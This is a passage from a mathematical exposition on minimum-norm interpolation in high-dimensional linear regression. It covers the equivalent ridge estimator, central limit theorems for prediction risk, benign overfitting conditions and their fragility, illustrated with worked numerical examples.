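In the earlier case with unequal variances and the signal in the high-variance directions, the risk was 1.36. If the test inputs are isotropic instead, the risk is about 1.6, while predicting zero has risk 0.375. Isotropic test inputs put more weight on the directions with low variance in training, where the estimate contains noise and no signal.

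### One fixed direction

For a unit vector u, the function g(b) = uᵀb is 1-Lipschitz, so the theorems apply to it, but they show only that uᵀθ̂ is within ε of the mean uᵀ(Σ + κI)⁻¹Σθ. The scatter of uᵀθ̂ between training sets is of order n^(−1/2), or 0.079 in the running example with n = 100. The bound for Gaussian features is informative only when ε is larger than about p^(−1/4), which is 0.27 at p = 200. The theorem therefore locates the centre of the distribution with an error larger than the distribution's width. Predicting at x0 multiplies both the scatter and the allowed error by ‖x0‖, which is about √p, so the scatter becomes of order one while the allowed error grows like p^(1/4).

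A sharper bound of the same form could not give a limit theorem. It would still show that a quantity is nearly the same in every training set, whereas √n uᵀθ̂ varies between training sets. A limit theorem has to compare probabilities. The histogram result does this for a coordinate chosen at random, so Lam and colleagues describe Han and Xu's confidence intervals as correct on average across coordinates.

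With isotropic Gaussian features, one can find the law in a fixed direction by symmetry, and it does not always agree with the equivalent model. Let ‖θ‖ = 1. Rotating the feature space around θ leaves the distribution of the training data unchanged and rotates θ̂ in the same way. Hence

θ̂ = αθ + r u,

where u is uniformly distributed over the unit vectors orthogonal to θ and independent of the numbers α and r. In the running example α tends to 1/2 and r² to 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25.

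If x0 has length √p and is orthogonal to θ, the prediction is r x0ᵀu, which tends to N(0, 1.25), as the equivalent model predicts. If x0 = √p θ, the prediction is √p α, and its variance has two parts:

- θᵀPθ has a Beta distribution with variance close to 2(n/p)(1 − n/p)/p = 0.5/p;
- label noise adds a variance of about 1/p to α.

The prediction therefore has variance 1.5. The equivalent model gives a variance of 1.25, so it understates the standard deviation by about 9%. If x0 has correlation ρ with θ, the prediction's variance is 1.25 + 0.25ρ².

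A fresh test input has ρ² of about 1/p, so the discrepancy disappears for typical inputs. It also has no effect on averages over many coordinates. But if only the first feature has a nonzero coefficient, θ̂_1 is the component of the estimate along θ, and the equivalent model gives it the wrong variance.

*De-biasing convex regularized estimators and interval estimation in linear models* (Bellec and Zhang, 2019) has a similar qualification. With Gaussian features and noise, Bellec and Zhang prove normal limits for corrected estimates in most fixed directions, with "most" defined precisely. When p ≥ n, their general theorem requires a strongly convex penalty, such as ridge with a positive penalty, so it does not cover the interpolator. The central limit theorem of Lam and colleagues covers each fixed direction, but its centre still varies with the training inputs.

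### How the proof works

Write X = ZΣ^{1/2}, where Z has independent entries with mean zero and variance one, and let w = Σ^{1/2}(b − θ) be the error of a candidate b. Then b fits every label exactly when Zw = ε, so θ̂ solves

min_w max_v vᵀ(Zw − ε) + ½‖θ + Σ^{−1/2}w‖²,

in which v is a vector of n Lagrange multipliers. For Gaussian features, the proof uses the convex Gaussian min-max theorem. This theorem lets one replace vᵀZw, which involves np random numbers, by

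‖w‖hᵀv − ‖v‖gᵀw,

where h and g are independent standard Gaussian vectors of lengths n and p. The probability that the original optimal value falls below t is at most twice the probability that the simplified value does. If the problem is convex in w and concave in v, on convex and compact sets, the same holds for exceeding t. A simplified value that concentrates near a constant therefore forces the original value to the same constant.

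The simplified problem leads to both fixed-point equations. For ‖v‖ = β, the best choice of v gives

β(‖ ‖w‖h − ε ‖ − gᵀw),

and for large n the norm inside is close to √(n(‖w‖² + σ²)). Since β can be arbitrarily large, the maximum is infinite unless

gᵀw ≥ √(n(‖w‖² + σ²)).

One inequality has replaced the n equations Zw = ε. Minimising ½‖b‖² under this constraint gives, for some positive multiplier μ,

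b = μΣ^{1/2}(g − w/s), with s² = (‖w‖² + σ²)/n.

Setting κ = s/μ and substituting w = Σ^{1/2}(b − θ) turns this into (Σ + κI)b = Σ^{1/2}(Σ^{1/2}θ + s g), whose solution b is the equivalent ridge estimator. The definition of s is the noise equation. The constraint holds with equality, so gᵀw = ns. The average of gᵀw is s Σ_j λ_j/(λ_j + κ), and setting this equal to ns gives the equation for κ.

Han and Xu pass from optimal values to the estimator itself by considering the set of all w for which g(b) differs from E g(θ̃) by at least ε. On this set the simplified objective exceeds its minimum by an amount of order ε². The one-sided comparison does not require convexity, so the original objective also exceeds its minimum there, and θ̂ cannot lie in the set. Optimal values deviate by δ with probability of order exp(−pδ²/C), and setting δ = ε² gives the ε⁴ in the theorem.

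The zero penalty is harder to handle because the comparison needs compact sets. A positive penalty adds a negative multiple of ‖v‖² to the objective, which keeps the best v bounded, but this term vanishes when the penalty is zero. Han and Xu therefore solve for the best v, which is proportional to (XXᵀ)⁻¹y, and show that its scaled length stays bounded with high probability. This works only if p/n stays away from one, so that the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ/p stays away from zero. They then extend the result to all penalties at once by showing that θ̂ and θ̃ vary smoothly with the penalty.

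For features that are not Gaussian, Han and Xu show that replacing Z by a Gaussian matrix barely changes the optimal value. The inequalities they use apply when the entries of both w and v are spread out, which delocalisation ensures at the solution for most signals. But on the set of bad w, the best v need not be spread out. Another inequality does not require this of v, but it fails when the penalty is zero.

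They avoid this by using a small positive penalty η instead. The penalty can only lower the objective, so a lower bound with the penalty is also a lower bound without it. The penalty changes the optimal value by only O(η). The error in the comparison grows as η shrinks, so η has to stay positive.

### The Lasso and other norms

Similar equivalences hold for other estimators. Bellec and Zhang summarise earlier work showing that, with isotropic Gaussian features, the lasso behaves on average like soft-thresholding applied to values with distribution N(θ_j, (σ² + R)/n). Soft-thresholding moves each value towards zero by a fixed amount and stops at zero. Here R is the excess risk of the lasso, so the effective noise has the same form as for the interpolator. *The distribution of the Lasso* (2018) gives results that hold simultaneously over a range of penalties, provided the range is bounded away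 from zero.

Varma and Hassibi (2025), in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, study exact fits that minimise other convex functions of the coefficients, including the ℓ1, ℓ3 and ℓ∞ norms. For Gaussian features, they derive two equations in two unknowns and a limit for averages over coordinates, with a different shrinkage rule in place of the ridge formula. In the proportional regime, fitting noise adds excess risk whichever norm is minimised. Every exact fit satisfies Zw = ε, so its excess risk ‖w‖² is at least εᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹ε, which tends to σ²/(c − 1). In the running example this lower bound is 1 and the minimum-norm interpolator has excess risk 1.5, but reaching the bound would require knowing θ.

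When p is much larger than n and the signal is sparse, the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm has excess risk close to σ²/log(p/n) for isotropic Gaussian features. Earlier work obtained this rate from the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, and Kur and Pathak recover it with geometric arguments. Outside the ℓ2 case, most results still assume Gaussian inputs. According to *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, the exceptions include sharp risk bounds for ℓ_q norms with q between 1 and 2, which need only sub-Gaussian inputs.

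## How much the risk varies between training sets

The formulas for B and V give the limit of the excess risk R = B + V, but with finite data R depends on which inputs are in the training set. Li, Xie and Wang (2021) prove central limit theorems for this variation in *Asymptotic Normality and Confidence Intervals for Prediction Risk*. For p > n, they assume isotropic features with independent entries of mean zero, variance one and finite fourth moment ν4, and let p/n tend to c > 1.

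### Two rates of fluctuation

For a fixed signal θ, the theorem states that

√p (R − (1 − n/p)‖θ‖² − σ²n/(p − n)) → N(0, 2(c − 1)‖θ‖⁴/c²).

The risk varies between training sets by an amount of order p^(−1/2), and in the limit the noise variance does not affect the size of this variation.

The rate changes if the risk is also averaged over random signals. Let the coefficients of θ be independent with mean zero and variance 1/p, so that the expected squared length is one, and average R over θ. With Gaussian features,

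p (R − (1 − n/p) − σ²n/(p − n)) → N(cσ²/(c − 1)², 2c³σ⁴/(c − 1)⁴).

Now the variation is only of order 1/p, and it depends only on the noise.

The difference comes from B, which for isotropic features is ‖θ‖² − θᵀPθ. With Gaussian features, P projects onto a random n-dimensional subspace. The projected length has the same distribution if we instead fix the subspace and randomise the vector, so we can take the subspace to be the first n coordinates and θ to be a random point on a sphere. If ‖θ‖ = 1, each squared coordinate has mean 1/p and variance of about 2/p². Adding n of them gives a variance of about 2n/p², which the constraint that all p add up to one multiplies by 1 − n/p. So θᵀPθ, the share of the squared signal that the training inputs capture, has variance of about 2(n/p)(1 − n/p)/p, which is the constant in the first theorem divided by p. In the running example with n = 100, this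 share has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

Averaging over all directions of θ removes this variation completely, because the average captured share is tr(P)/p = n/p for every training set. Only V still varies. It is σ² times a sum of n inverse eigenvalues, each of order 1/p. If the eigenvalues were independent, the sum would vary by order p^(−1/2). But the eigenvalues of a random matrix repel each other and spread out quite evenly, so most of their fluctuations cancel. For Gaussian features the exact variance is

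Var(V) = 2σ⁴n(p − 1) / [(p − n)(p − n − 1)²(p − n − 3)],

which is of order 1/p² in the proportional regime.

Hu, Yang and Han (2024), in *CLT for Generalized Linear Spectral Statistics of High-dimensional Sample Covariance Matrices*, give a more general rule for traces tr(f(S)M), where S is the sample covariance matrix, f a smooth function and M a fixed weighting matrix. They find that the rate depends on √(n/rank(M)). A fixed signal corresponds to M = θθᵀ, which has rank one, while averaging over all directions makes M proportional to the identity, which has rank p. Averaging over k orthogonal directions would give fluctuations of order 1/√(kn), which lies between these two cases. The theorem does not strictly cover the projection P. When p > n, it requires f to be analytic on an interval that includes zero, and P corresponds to a function that jumps at zero.

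When the features are not Gaussian, the constant for a fixed signal also depends on how θ is spread across them. If the features are ±1 and only one coefficient is nonzero, the corresponding column of X has length exactly √n, whereas the length of a Gaussian column varies. The variance of B is therefore a factor of c smaller than the formula gives. The theorem's constant is correct for signals spread over many features.

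### An interval for 100 samples and 150 features

With n = 100, p = 150, ‖θ‖² = σ² = 1 and Gaussian features, the limiting risk is 2.33. Although the variance of V (about 108/p²) vanishes faster in the limit than the variance of B (at most 0.67/p), it is larger at this size. Li, Xie and Wang therefore recommend a corrected interval that includes both variances and the shift in the mean of V.

The result depends on how the signal arises:

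| Signal | Variance from B | Variance from V | 95% interval for R |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed, with ‖θ‖ = 1 | 0.0030 | 0.0048 | 2.37 ± 0.17 |
| drawn once at random, then held fixed | 0.0044 | 0.0048 | 2.37 ± 0.19 |
| averaged over random draws | 0 | 0.0048 | 2.37 ± 0.14 |

In the second row the coefficients are independent draws from N(0, 1/p), so the length of the signal varies too, which raises the variance of B. V contributes 52% of the total variance in this row. Without the correction, the interval would be 2.33 ± 0.13 and would contain the risk only about 78% of the time. B and V contribute equally at p = 162, and V's share falls to 10% at p = 1,500.

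Li, Xie and Wang tested the second kind of interval in simulations with Gaussian features and p = 1.5n, using 1,000 repetitions for each value of p. The nominal 95% interval contained the risk in 93.8% of repetitions at p = 150, 94.7% at p = 300 and 94.4% at p = 450. The simulation error is about 0.7 percentage points, so all three results are compatible with 95%.

These simulations are far from the interpolation threshold. Close to it, the corrected formula underestimates how much V varies. With 100 samples and 110 features, the formula gives V a standard deviation of 1.48, while the exact value is 1.96. When p − n is 3 or less, the variance of V is infinite.

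Li, Xie and Wang conclude from the widths of their intervals that overparameterisation makes predictive performance more random. With 150 samples and 100 features, V has exactly the same distribution as with 100 samples and 150 features, but B is zero. The standard deviation of the risk is 0.07 in that case, compared with 0.09 for the interpolator with a fixed signal, so the increase comes from B.

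The intervals describe R, while the risk R(θ̂) of one trained model also depends on the label noise. For isotropic features and fixed inputs,

R(θ̂) = B + εᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε,

and with Gaussian noise its standard deviation in this example is about 0.5, more than five times that of R. An interval of ±0.19 is therefore far too narrow for someone who wants to know how well a particular fitted model predicts.

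Computing the interval also requires σ² and ‖θ‖. A 10% error in σ² moves the interval's centre by 0.2, more than half its width, so uncertainty about σ² can easily matter more than the variation between training sets.

### When more data raises the risk

At fixed p, collecting more samples brings n closer to the interpolation threshold. B falls and V rises, so their sum can rise or fall. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, shows this for isotropic Gaussian features: an extra sample never raises the bias, but it increases the noise term.

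The change from one new sample has an exact formula for isotropic features. Let r be the part of the new input orthogonal to the existing training inputs, and let a be the vector of weights that the current model uses to predict at that input. Inverting the enlarged matrix XXᵀ block by block gives

change in R = [σ²(1 + ‖a‖²) − (θᵀr)²] / ‖r‖².

The leave-one-out error on the new label is the missed signal θᵀr plus noise of variance σ²(1 + ‖a‖²). Adding the sample lowers the risk only if (θᵀr)² exceeds this variance.

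For Gaussian features, averaging over the new input gives

(σ² + V)/(p − n − 2) − B/(p − n).

Hence an additional sample raises the risk on average whenever B is smaller than V + σ². In the limit this means that n has passed the minimum of the risk found earlier, at p/n = √S/(√S − 1) with S = ‖θ‖²/σ²:

n > p(1 − 1/√S).

If S ≤ 1, every sample up to the threshold raises the risk on average. In the running example, θᵀr is roughly normal with variance 1/2 and the noise has variance 2, so about 95% of new inputs raise the risk.

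This average does not settle what happens with a particular training set, which is where the intervals help. Suppose p = 200, σ² = 1 and the signal is fixed with ‖θ‖² = 4, so that the risk is lowest near n = 100:

| n | mean of B | mean of V | 95% interval for R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 0.34 | 3.34 ± 0.34 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.01 | 3.01 ± 0.39 |
| 150 | 1 | 3.06 | 4.06 ± 0.39 |

The intervals for 100 and 150 samples do not overlap. With 100 samples, the risk is above its interval with probability 2.5%, and with 150 samples it is below its interval with the same probability. So, up to the normal approximation, the risk is higher with 150 samples than with 100 with probability at least 95%, whether the larger training set contains the smaller one or is entirely new. The average risk falls between 50 and 100 samples, but those intervals overlap, so they do not guarantee an improvement for every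 pair of training sets.

At a fixed ratio of samples to parameters, the interval widths shrink like p^(−1/2). The gap between the limiting risks at two different ratios stays the same, so if those limits differ, the probability that the risks are in the predicted order tends to one. Each extra sample changes the average risk by an amount of order 1/p, so it takes on the order of √p extra samples for the change to stand out from the variation between training sets. In the running example, the intervals for 100 and 113 samples no longer overlap.

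The harm comes from fitting the labels exactly. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, prove that with isotropic Gaussian features and the best ridge penalty, the expected risk never rises with an additional sample, for any θ, n and p. Their argument is short. The best penalty on ‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖² is λ = pσ²/‖θ‖², which does not depend on n, and with it the expected excess risk is the average of

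Σ_{i=1}^{p} σ²/(s_i² + pσ²/‖θ‖²),

where s_i is zero for i > n. Adding a row to X can only raise the singular values, so every term falls or stays the same. For the interpolator, V has a term only for each nonzero singular value. A new sample adds a term, which is large if the new singular value is small. In the case with ‖θ‖² = 4, the limiting risk with the best penalty falls from 3.24 to 2.56 and then to 2.00 as n goes from 50 to 100 to 150.

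Nakkiran and colleagues also prove that the risk stays monotone when the penalty is larger than the best one. But they construct a counterexample, with non-Gaussian inputs and noise whose variance depends on the input, in which the risk rises with more samples even with the best ridge penalty. For Gaussian features with unequal variances, they conjecture that the risk is monotone, and their numerical checks support this.

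### Unequal feature variances

Li, Li and Wang (2026), in *On Eigenvector Statistics of Large-Dimensional Sample Covariance Matrices with Applications*, extend the theorem for V to a general covariance Σ. With p/n tending to c > 1, they show that

p (V − σ² df2/(n − df2)) → N(μ_V, τ_V²),

where df2 is computed from the actual n and the actual eigenvalues of Σ. They write the centre as a contour integral, which works out to the formula for V derived earlier. The mean μ_V and the variance τ_V² are also contour integrals, and depend on the limiting distribution of the eigenvalues. The theorem requires the eigenvalues of Σ to lie between two positive constants. The features need not be Gaussian, but the underlying independent entries must have fourth moment 3, as a Gaussian does, which excludes ±1 features.

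V therefore varies by order 1/p for any covariance whose eigenvalues are bounded in this way. Li, Li and Wang do not obtain a limit theorem for the total risk. That would require a result for B, whose fluctuations may depend on how θ lies relative to the eigenvectors of Σ. For a fixed signal, B dominates the variation when p is large, so B, which their theorem does not cover, determines the width of the interval in the limit.

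## Benign overfitting: when the variance vanishes

How much the fitted label noise harms an interpolator's predictions depends on v = df2/n, the effective number of directions in which the model fits noise, per training sample. This number lies between zero and one, and the variance formula becomes

V = σ² v/(1 − v).

Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026), in *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, use v to define three kinds of overfitting, whose names come from Mallinar and colleagues (2022). As n grows, overfitting is

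- benign if v tends to zero, so that V does too;
- tempered if v tends to a number strictly between zero and one, so that V tends to a positive constant;
- catastrophic if v tends to one, so that V goes to infinity.

These definitions concern only the noise, and the whole excess risk vanishes only if B does too. With isotropic features, v is n/p, which tends to zero if p grows much faster than n. But B then tends to ‖θ‖², which is the excess risk of always predicting zero.

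Power laws illustrate how the eigenvalues determine which of the three cases occurs. Suppose there are infinitely many features and λ_j = j^(−α) with α > 1. If we replace the sums for n and df2 by integrals, v tends to 1 − 1/α and V to σ²(α − 1). The overfitting is tempered, and at α = 2 the noise in a typical prediction has the same variance as the noise in a single label. For exponentially decaying eigenvalues, λ_j = exp(−j/τ), the same calculation gives n − df2 ≈ τ, so V grows like σ²n/τ and the overfitting is catastrophic. Faster decay spreads the noise over fewer directions. As α falls towards 1, V falls towards zero, so benign overfitting needs eigenvalues that decay very slowly.

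### How weak directions absorb the noise

Take n = 1,000 samples, ten strong directions with eigenvalue 1 and a million weak ones with eigenvalue 10⁻⁴. The equation for the implicit ridge is

10/(1 + κ) + 100/(10⁻⁴ + κ) = 1,000,

which gives κ ≈ 0.101. The strong directions contribute 8.25 to df2 and the weak ones 0.98, so df2 ≈ 9.2 and V ≈ 0.0093σ². Ordinary least squares on the ten strong features alone would have a variance of 0.0101σ². The interpolator fits a thousand noisy labels exactly and still suffers slightly less from the noise, because it also shrinks the strong coefficients.

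The matrix XXᵀ shows why. It is a sum of a strong part, which has rank ten, and a weak part, which is the matrix of inner products between the weak components of the training inputs. Each weak component has squared length of about 100, the total variance of the weak directions. Two different weak components have an inner product with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The weak part is therefore close to 100 times the identity matrix, and random matrix theory puts its eigenvalues between about 94 and 106. Replacing it by 100·I gives

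XXᵀ ≈ (strong part) + 100·I,

which is the matrix that appears in ridge regression on the ten strong features with nη = 100, or η = 0.1. Bartlett and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which all eigenvalues of the weak part agree up to a constant factor once there are enough weak directions of similar size.

The weak directions fit the residuals that a ridge fit leaves. To correct a residual e_i at training input x_i, the model adds the weak component of x_i to θ̂ with weight e_i/100. This changes the prediction at x_i by 100 · e_i/100 = e_i, but at a new input by only about ±0.001e_i. The sum of a thousand such terms with independent signs has a standard deviation of about 0.03σ, or a variance of 0.001σ². So the fitted function is a smooth ridge fit with a narrow spike at every training input, and a new input almost never lands on a spike.

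The estimated coefficients are much less accurate than the predictions. The noise adds about 10σ² to ‖θ̂‖², but nearly all of this is in the weak directions, where the inputs have variance 10⁻⁴, so it adds only about 10 × 10⁻⁴σ² = 0.001σ² to the risk. With ‖θ‖ = σ = 1, ‖θ̂ − θ‖² is about ten times ‖θ‖². The low risk also depends on the test inputs having the same covariance as the training inputs. If the test inputs had variance 1 in every direction, the excess risk would be about 10 instead of 0.02.

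### The effective-rank conditions

The same split works for any covariance. Order the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and call the first k strong. Let T be the sum of the remaining eigenvalues and S the sum of their squares. The weak part of XXᵀ is then close to T·I, and the model behaves like ridge regression with nη = T. Each strong direction costs about σ²/n, as in ordinary least squares. The weights on the training inputs are about ε_i/T, so the weak directions cost about σ²nS/T². Together,

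V ≈ σ²(k/n + nS/T²).

Bartlett and colleagues express this through two effective ranks,

r_k = T/λ_{k+1} and R_k = T²/S,

where R_k has nothing to do with the excess risk R. Both count the weak directions, and both equal the actual number if all weak eigenvalues are equal. Otherwise they are smaller, and r_k is the smaller of the two. The split point k* is the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn, where b is a constant. Beyond this point the weak directions are numerous and even enough to act as a multiple of the identity.

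Their main theorem assumes that the inputs are linear transformations of independent sub-Gaussian variables and that the noise is sub-Gaussian. If k* is at least a constant fraction of n, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ². Otherwise the contribution of the noise lies between two constant multiples of

k*/n + n/R_{k*},

and the contribution of the signal is at most a constant times ‖θ‖²λ_1√(r_0/n) when r_0 ≤ n and n is large. A sequence of covariances is benign in their sense if r_0/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all tend to zero.

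One can also derive the variance conditions from the implicit ridge, as Imanov and colleagues do. The strong directions are now those with λ_j ≥ κ. Their fractions λ_j/(λ_j + κ) lie between 1/2 and 1, while each weak fraction lies between λ_j/(2κ) and λ_j/κ. The fractions add up to n, so if k ≤ n/2, κ lies between T/(2n) and 2T/n. The sum of the squared fractions, df2, is of order k + S/κ², which is of order k + n²S/T². Dividing by n gives the expression above, with v between (1/4)(k/n + nS/(4T²)) and k/n + 4nS/T².

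In the spiked example, k* = 10 because r_9 = 101 is well below n and r_10 is a million. The estimate k*/n + n/R_{k*} is 0.011, compared with 0.0093 from the formula. The bound on the signal's contribution is much looser. Since r_0 = 110, √(r_0/n) is 0.33, while a unit signal along a strong direction has B = 0.0085. The theorem holds for every θ of a given length and leaves its constants unspecified, so it is more useful for determining whether the risk vanishes than for estimating its size.

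Limiting the effect of noise requires many weak directions with similar eigenvalues, but recovering the signal requires the sum of all eigenvalues to be small compared with n, because that sum sets the size of the implicit ridge. Bartlett and colleagues give two ways to satisfy both conditions. The first keeps Σ fixed, with infinitely many features and eigenvalues λ_j = 1/(j^α log^β(j + 1)). Such a covariance is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1, which makes the sum barely finite. Even then, the variance falls slowly. With β = 2, both k*/n and n/R_{k*} are of order 1/log n, which is about 0.07 at a million samples.

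The second way to get benign overfitting is to let the dimension grow with n. Exponentially decaying eigenvalues are catastrophic by themselves, but adding independent noise of variance ε to each of p features can make the covariance benign. This happens exactly when p grows faster than n and the total added variance εp is small compared with n, but not exponentially small. If it were exponentially small, the index at which the original eigenvalues fall to the noise level would be proportional to n, and k*/n would not vanish. The spiked example is of this second type, which Bartlett and colleagues regard as the generic case because it tolerates a wide range of spectra.

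The number of weak directions matters as much as their total variance. Spreading the same total of 100 over 10,000 directions instead of a million raises V from 0.0093σ² to 0.12σ². With 2,000 weak directions, V is about σ².

### Low risk without valid intervals

In the spiked example, let σ = 1 and let θ be a unit vector along one of the strong directions. Then B = 0.0085 and V = 0.0093, so the interpolator's excess risk is 0.018, compared with 1 for predicting zero. At x0 = θ, the true value is 1.

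The equivalent ridge estimator gives a mean prediction of 1/(1 + κ) = 0.908 and a standard deviation of 0.029. The mean is 0.092 below the true value of 1, a gap of more than three standard deviations. An interval of ±1.96 standard deviations around the prediction therefore contains the true value in about 12% of training sets, although its nominal coverage is 95%.

This result comes from applying the formula in a regime that no theorem covers. Han and Xu assume that p/n and the average inverse eigenvalue stay bounded, but here they are 1,000 and about 10,000. In the isotropic example, the equivalent estimator also understated the spread of predictions along θ. That error appears small here, because the fraction of the coefficient that the model recovers varies by only about 0.004 between training sets. Including this variation raises the standard deviation from 0.0290 to 0.0291.

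The shift is about T/n and the standard deviation about σ/√n, so their ratio is roughly T/(σ√n). Keeping the ten strong directions, n = 1,000 and the million weak directions, but changing the total weak variance T, gives:

| T | B | V | Shift | Standard deviation | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.0109 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 94% |
| 30 | 0.0009 | 0.0105 | 0.029 | 0.031 | 84% |
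| 100 | 0.0085 | 0.0093 | 0.092 | 0.029 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.0035 | 0.50 | 0.018 | 0% |

T has to be small compared with n for the risk to vanish, and small compared with √n, a much stronger requirement, for the interval to be valid. If T grows like n^0.6 and the number of weak directions like n², the formulas give a risk and a coverage that both tend to zero.

The input x0 = θ is unfavourable because it has no component along the other nine strong directions, and such components would add scatter but no shift. At a typical new input, the shift and the scatter are both about 0.09, and the interval covers the true value about 85% of the time on average. This coverage is still clearly too low, even though the estimator's risk is within 0.02σ² of the best possible.

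### Why the proportional regime is never benign

V is at least σ²/(c − 1) for every covariance matrix, so it cannot vanish if p/n tends to a fixed c. If c > 1 and the features are well-conditioned, meaning that the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix lie between two positive constants, V cannot diverge either. This is because κ stays above a positive constant, so each fraction λ_j/(λ_j + κ) stays below a fixed number less than one, and so does v.

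Han and Xu's distributional theorems rest on these assumptions, so they cover only tempered overfitting. They do not cover the cases that made the estimator famous, in which interpolation predicts almost perfectly.

Han and Xu conjecture that their description also holds wherever the ℓ2 risk of the estimator exceeds order n^(−1/2). They appear to mean the root of the squared error, since n^(−1/2) is the usual rate for estimating a fixed number of coefficients. In the spiked example the root of the excess risk is 0.13, only about four times n^(−1/2). If the number of strong directions stayed fixed and T were small, the risk would be at that boundary. As evidence, Han and Xu cite progress on a different estimator, least squares under a convex constraint with Gaussian features.

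They also compare their explanation of implicit regularisation with that of Bartlett and colleagues. The argument that weak directions act as a ridge penalty determines the penalty's size only up to an unspecified constant, whereas κ gives it exactly to leading order. In the spiked example the two values are close, at 0.1 and 0.101. The values differ more when strong and weak directions are not clearly separated, as with a power law.

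### Fragility under changes of covariance

Benign overfitting depends on eigenvalues that are individually tiny, so small changes to the covariance can destroy it. Imanov and colleagues construct an example with one eigenvalue of 1 and n² eigenvalues of 1/n². The weak eigenvalues sum to 1, κ is about 1/n, and V is of order σ²/n. Raising n of the weak eigenvalues from 1/n² to 1/n changes the covariance by less than 1/n in operator norm (the largest change in variance along any direction) and affects only a fraction 1/n of the eigenvalues, but V then no longer tends to zero.

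To find the new limit, write κ = K/n. The n raised eigenvalues contribute n/(1 + K) to the sum that defines κ, and the other weak ones contribute about n/K, so

1/(1 + K) + 1/K = 1.

The solution is the golden ratio, K ≈ 1.618. The model now keeps a fraction 1/(1 + K) = 0.382 in each of the n raised directions, which gives v = 0.382² = 0.146 and V ≈ 0.17σ². In a simulation with n = 240 and p = 57,600, v was 0.151, and the formula gave 0.148.

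The raised eigenvalues increase the variance because they are now about as large as κ. A direction whose variance is far above κ adds almost 1 to df2, whatever its exact variance, and one far below κ adds almost 0. If one eigenvalue changes by a small factor, v changes by at most (2/n)f_j(1 − f_j) times the change in log λ_j, where f_j = λ_j/(λ_j + κ). The same happens in the spiked example, where increasing a thousand of the million weak eigenvalues from 10⁻⁴ to 0.1 raises V from 0.0093σ² to 0.18σ².

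In the other direction, a few enormous changes are harmless. Imanov and colleagues prove that if Σ changes by a matrix of rank k, however large, v changes by at most 3k/n. The proof needs only a few steps:

1. By Weyl's inequalities, the number of eigenvalues above any given level changes by at most k.
2. At fixed κ, the sum of the fractions f_j and the sum of their squares therefore each change by at most k.
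3. The value of κ then has to move so that the fractions add up to n again. All fractions move in the same direction, and the square of a fraction changes by at most twice as much as the fraction itself, so this step changes df2 by at most 2k.

The total change in df2 is at most 3k. Adding the ten strong directions to a million equal weak ones raises v from 0.001 to 0.0092, within the bound of 0.03. So, according to the formula, adding a few highly informative features to a model cannot turn benign overfitting into harmful overfitting.

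When Σ must be estimated, relative errors in its eigenvalues matter more than absolute ones. If every eigenvalue is known to within a factor of 1.1, v is known to within a factor of 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.5. The usual guarantee for an estimated covariance matrix is a small absolute error, which still allows large relative errors in the weak eigenvalues.

All these results concern the formula for V, and the actual variance can behave differently when the features are not close to Gaussian. Imanov and colleagues tested this on 3,000 random features of 1,797 images of handwritten digits, with n = 300. Multiplying the variance of 300 weak directions by 1,000 raised v from 0.53 to 0.73 in the formula and from 0.56 to 0.73 in simulation. Multiplying the variance of the five strongest directions by 1,000 changed neither value. Doing the same to the twenty strongest raised the simulated v to 0.78, while the formula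 predicted no change. This increase of 0.215 is slightly larger than the 0.2 that the rank bound allows. Imanov and colleagues attribute it to dependence between the strong and weak coordinates of real data, which no formula based only on the eigenvalues can capture.

### When the true relationship is not linear

The results so far assume that the average label at each input is exactly xᵀθ. In *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, Shamir (2022) drops this assumption and finds that the minimum-norm interpolator generally converges to the wrong linear rule. In his setting, the inputs have a fixed number of strong coordinates with an arbitrary distribution and a high-dimensional weak part whose samples are nearly orthogonal to one another.

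The reason follows from the mechanism above. Let t_i be the weak part of x_i. If the strong coefficients leave a residual e_i, the weak coefficients have to make it up, and the cheapest way adds e_i²/‖t_i‖² to the squared norm of the solution. The interpolator therefore minimises

Σ_i e_i²/‖t_i‖² + (squared length of the strong coefficients).

For large n the second term becomes negligible, leaving weighted least squares, in which samples with a short weak part get more weight. The weights do not change the coefficients if the true relationship is linear, or if ‖t_i‖ is the same for all samples or independent of everything else. Otherwise the weighted and unweighted solutions differ, and only the unweighted one minimises the expected squared error.

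For example, suppose there is one strong feature x, which takes the values ±1 and ±2 with equal probability, and y = x³. The best linear rule has slope E[x⁴]/E[x²] = 8.5/2.5 = 3.4. Suppose also that the weak part is twice as long for inputs with |x| = 2, as it would be if measurement noise grew with the signal. Those samples then get a quarter of the weight, and the interpolator's slope tends to 2.5. The best linear rule has a risk of 3.6, and the interpolator's risk is higher by (3.4 − 2.5)² × 2.5 ≈ 2.0, a gap that more data does not reduce.

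Shamir's second argument covers other loss functions. A predictor that fits every label exactly minimises the average training loss for squared error, absolute error and many other losses. But the best prediction on new data depends on the loss. It is the mean label for squared error and the median label for absolute error, which differ if the noise is skewed. Because gradient-based training leads to the same interpolator in each case, overfitting that is benign for one loss is generally not benign for another.

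Benign overfitting is easier to achieve in classification than in regression. Gradient methods for classification converge in direction to the predictor with the largest margin, and its strong coordinates approximately minimise a weighted squared hinge loss, which penalises points on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. Even if the weights distort the coefficients, the sign of the prediction is often still right. For linearly separable classes with some labels flipped at random, Shamir proves that for almost any distribution of the strong coordinates, benign overfitting occurs for at least some positive rate of label noise.

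### Other norms and dependent features

Optimisers other than gradient descent can lead to solutions that are smallest in a different norm. Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales each coordinate's step, leads in some settings to the solution with the smallest maximum coefficient, the ℓ∞ norm. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* extends the theory to minimum-ℓ_p-norm interpolation for every p > 1 (here the exponent of the norm, not the number of features), with independent sub-Gaussian features. For N weak features of equal variance s² and a bounded number of strong ones that carry the whole signal, the conditions are

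s²N^(2/q) ≪ n ≪ N^min(2/q, 1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

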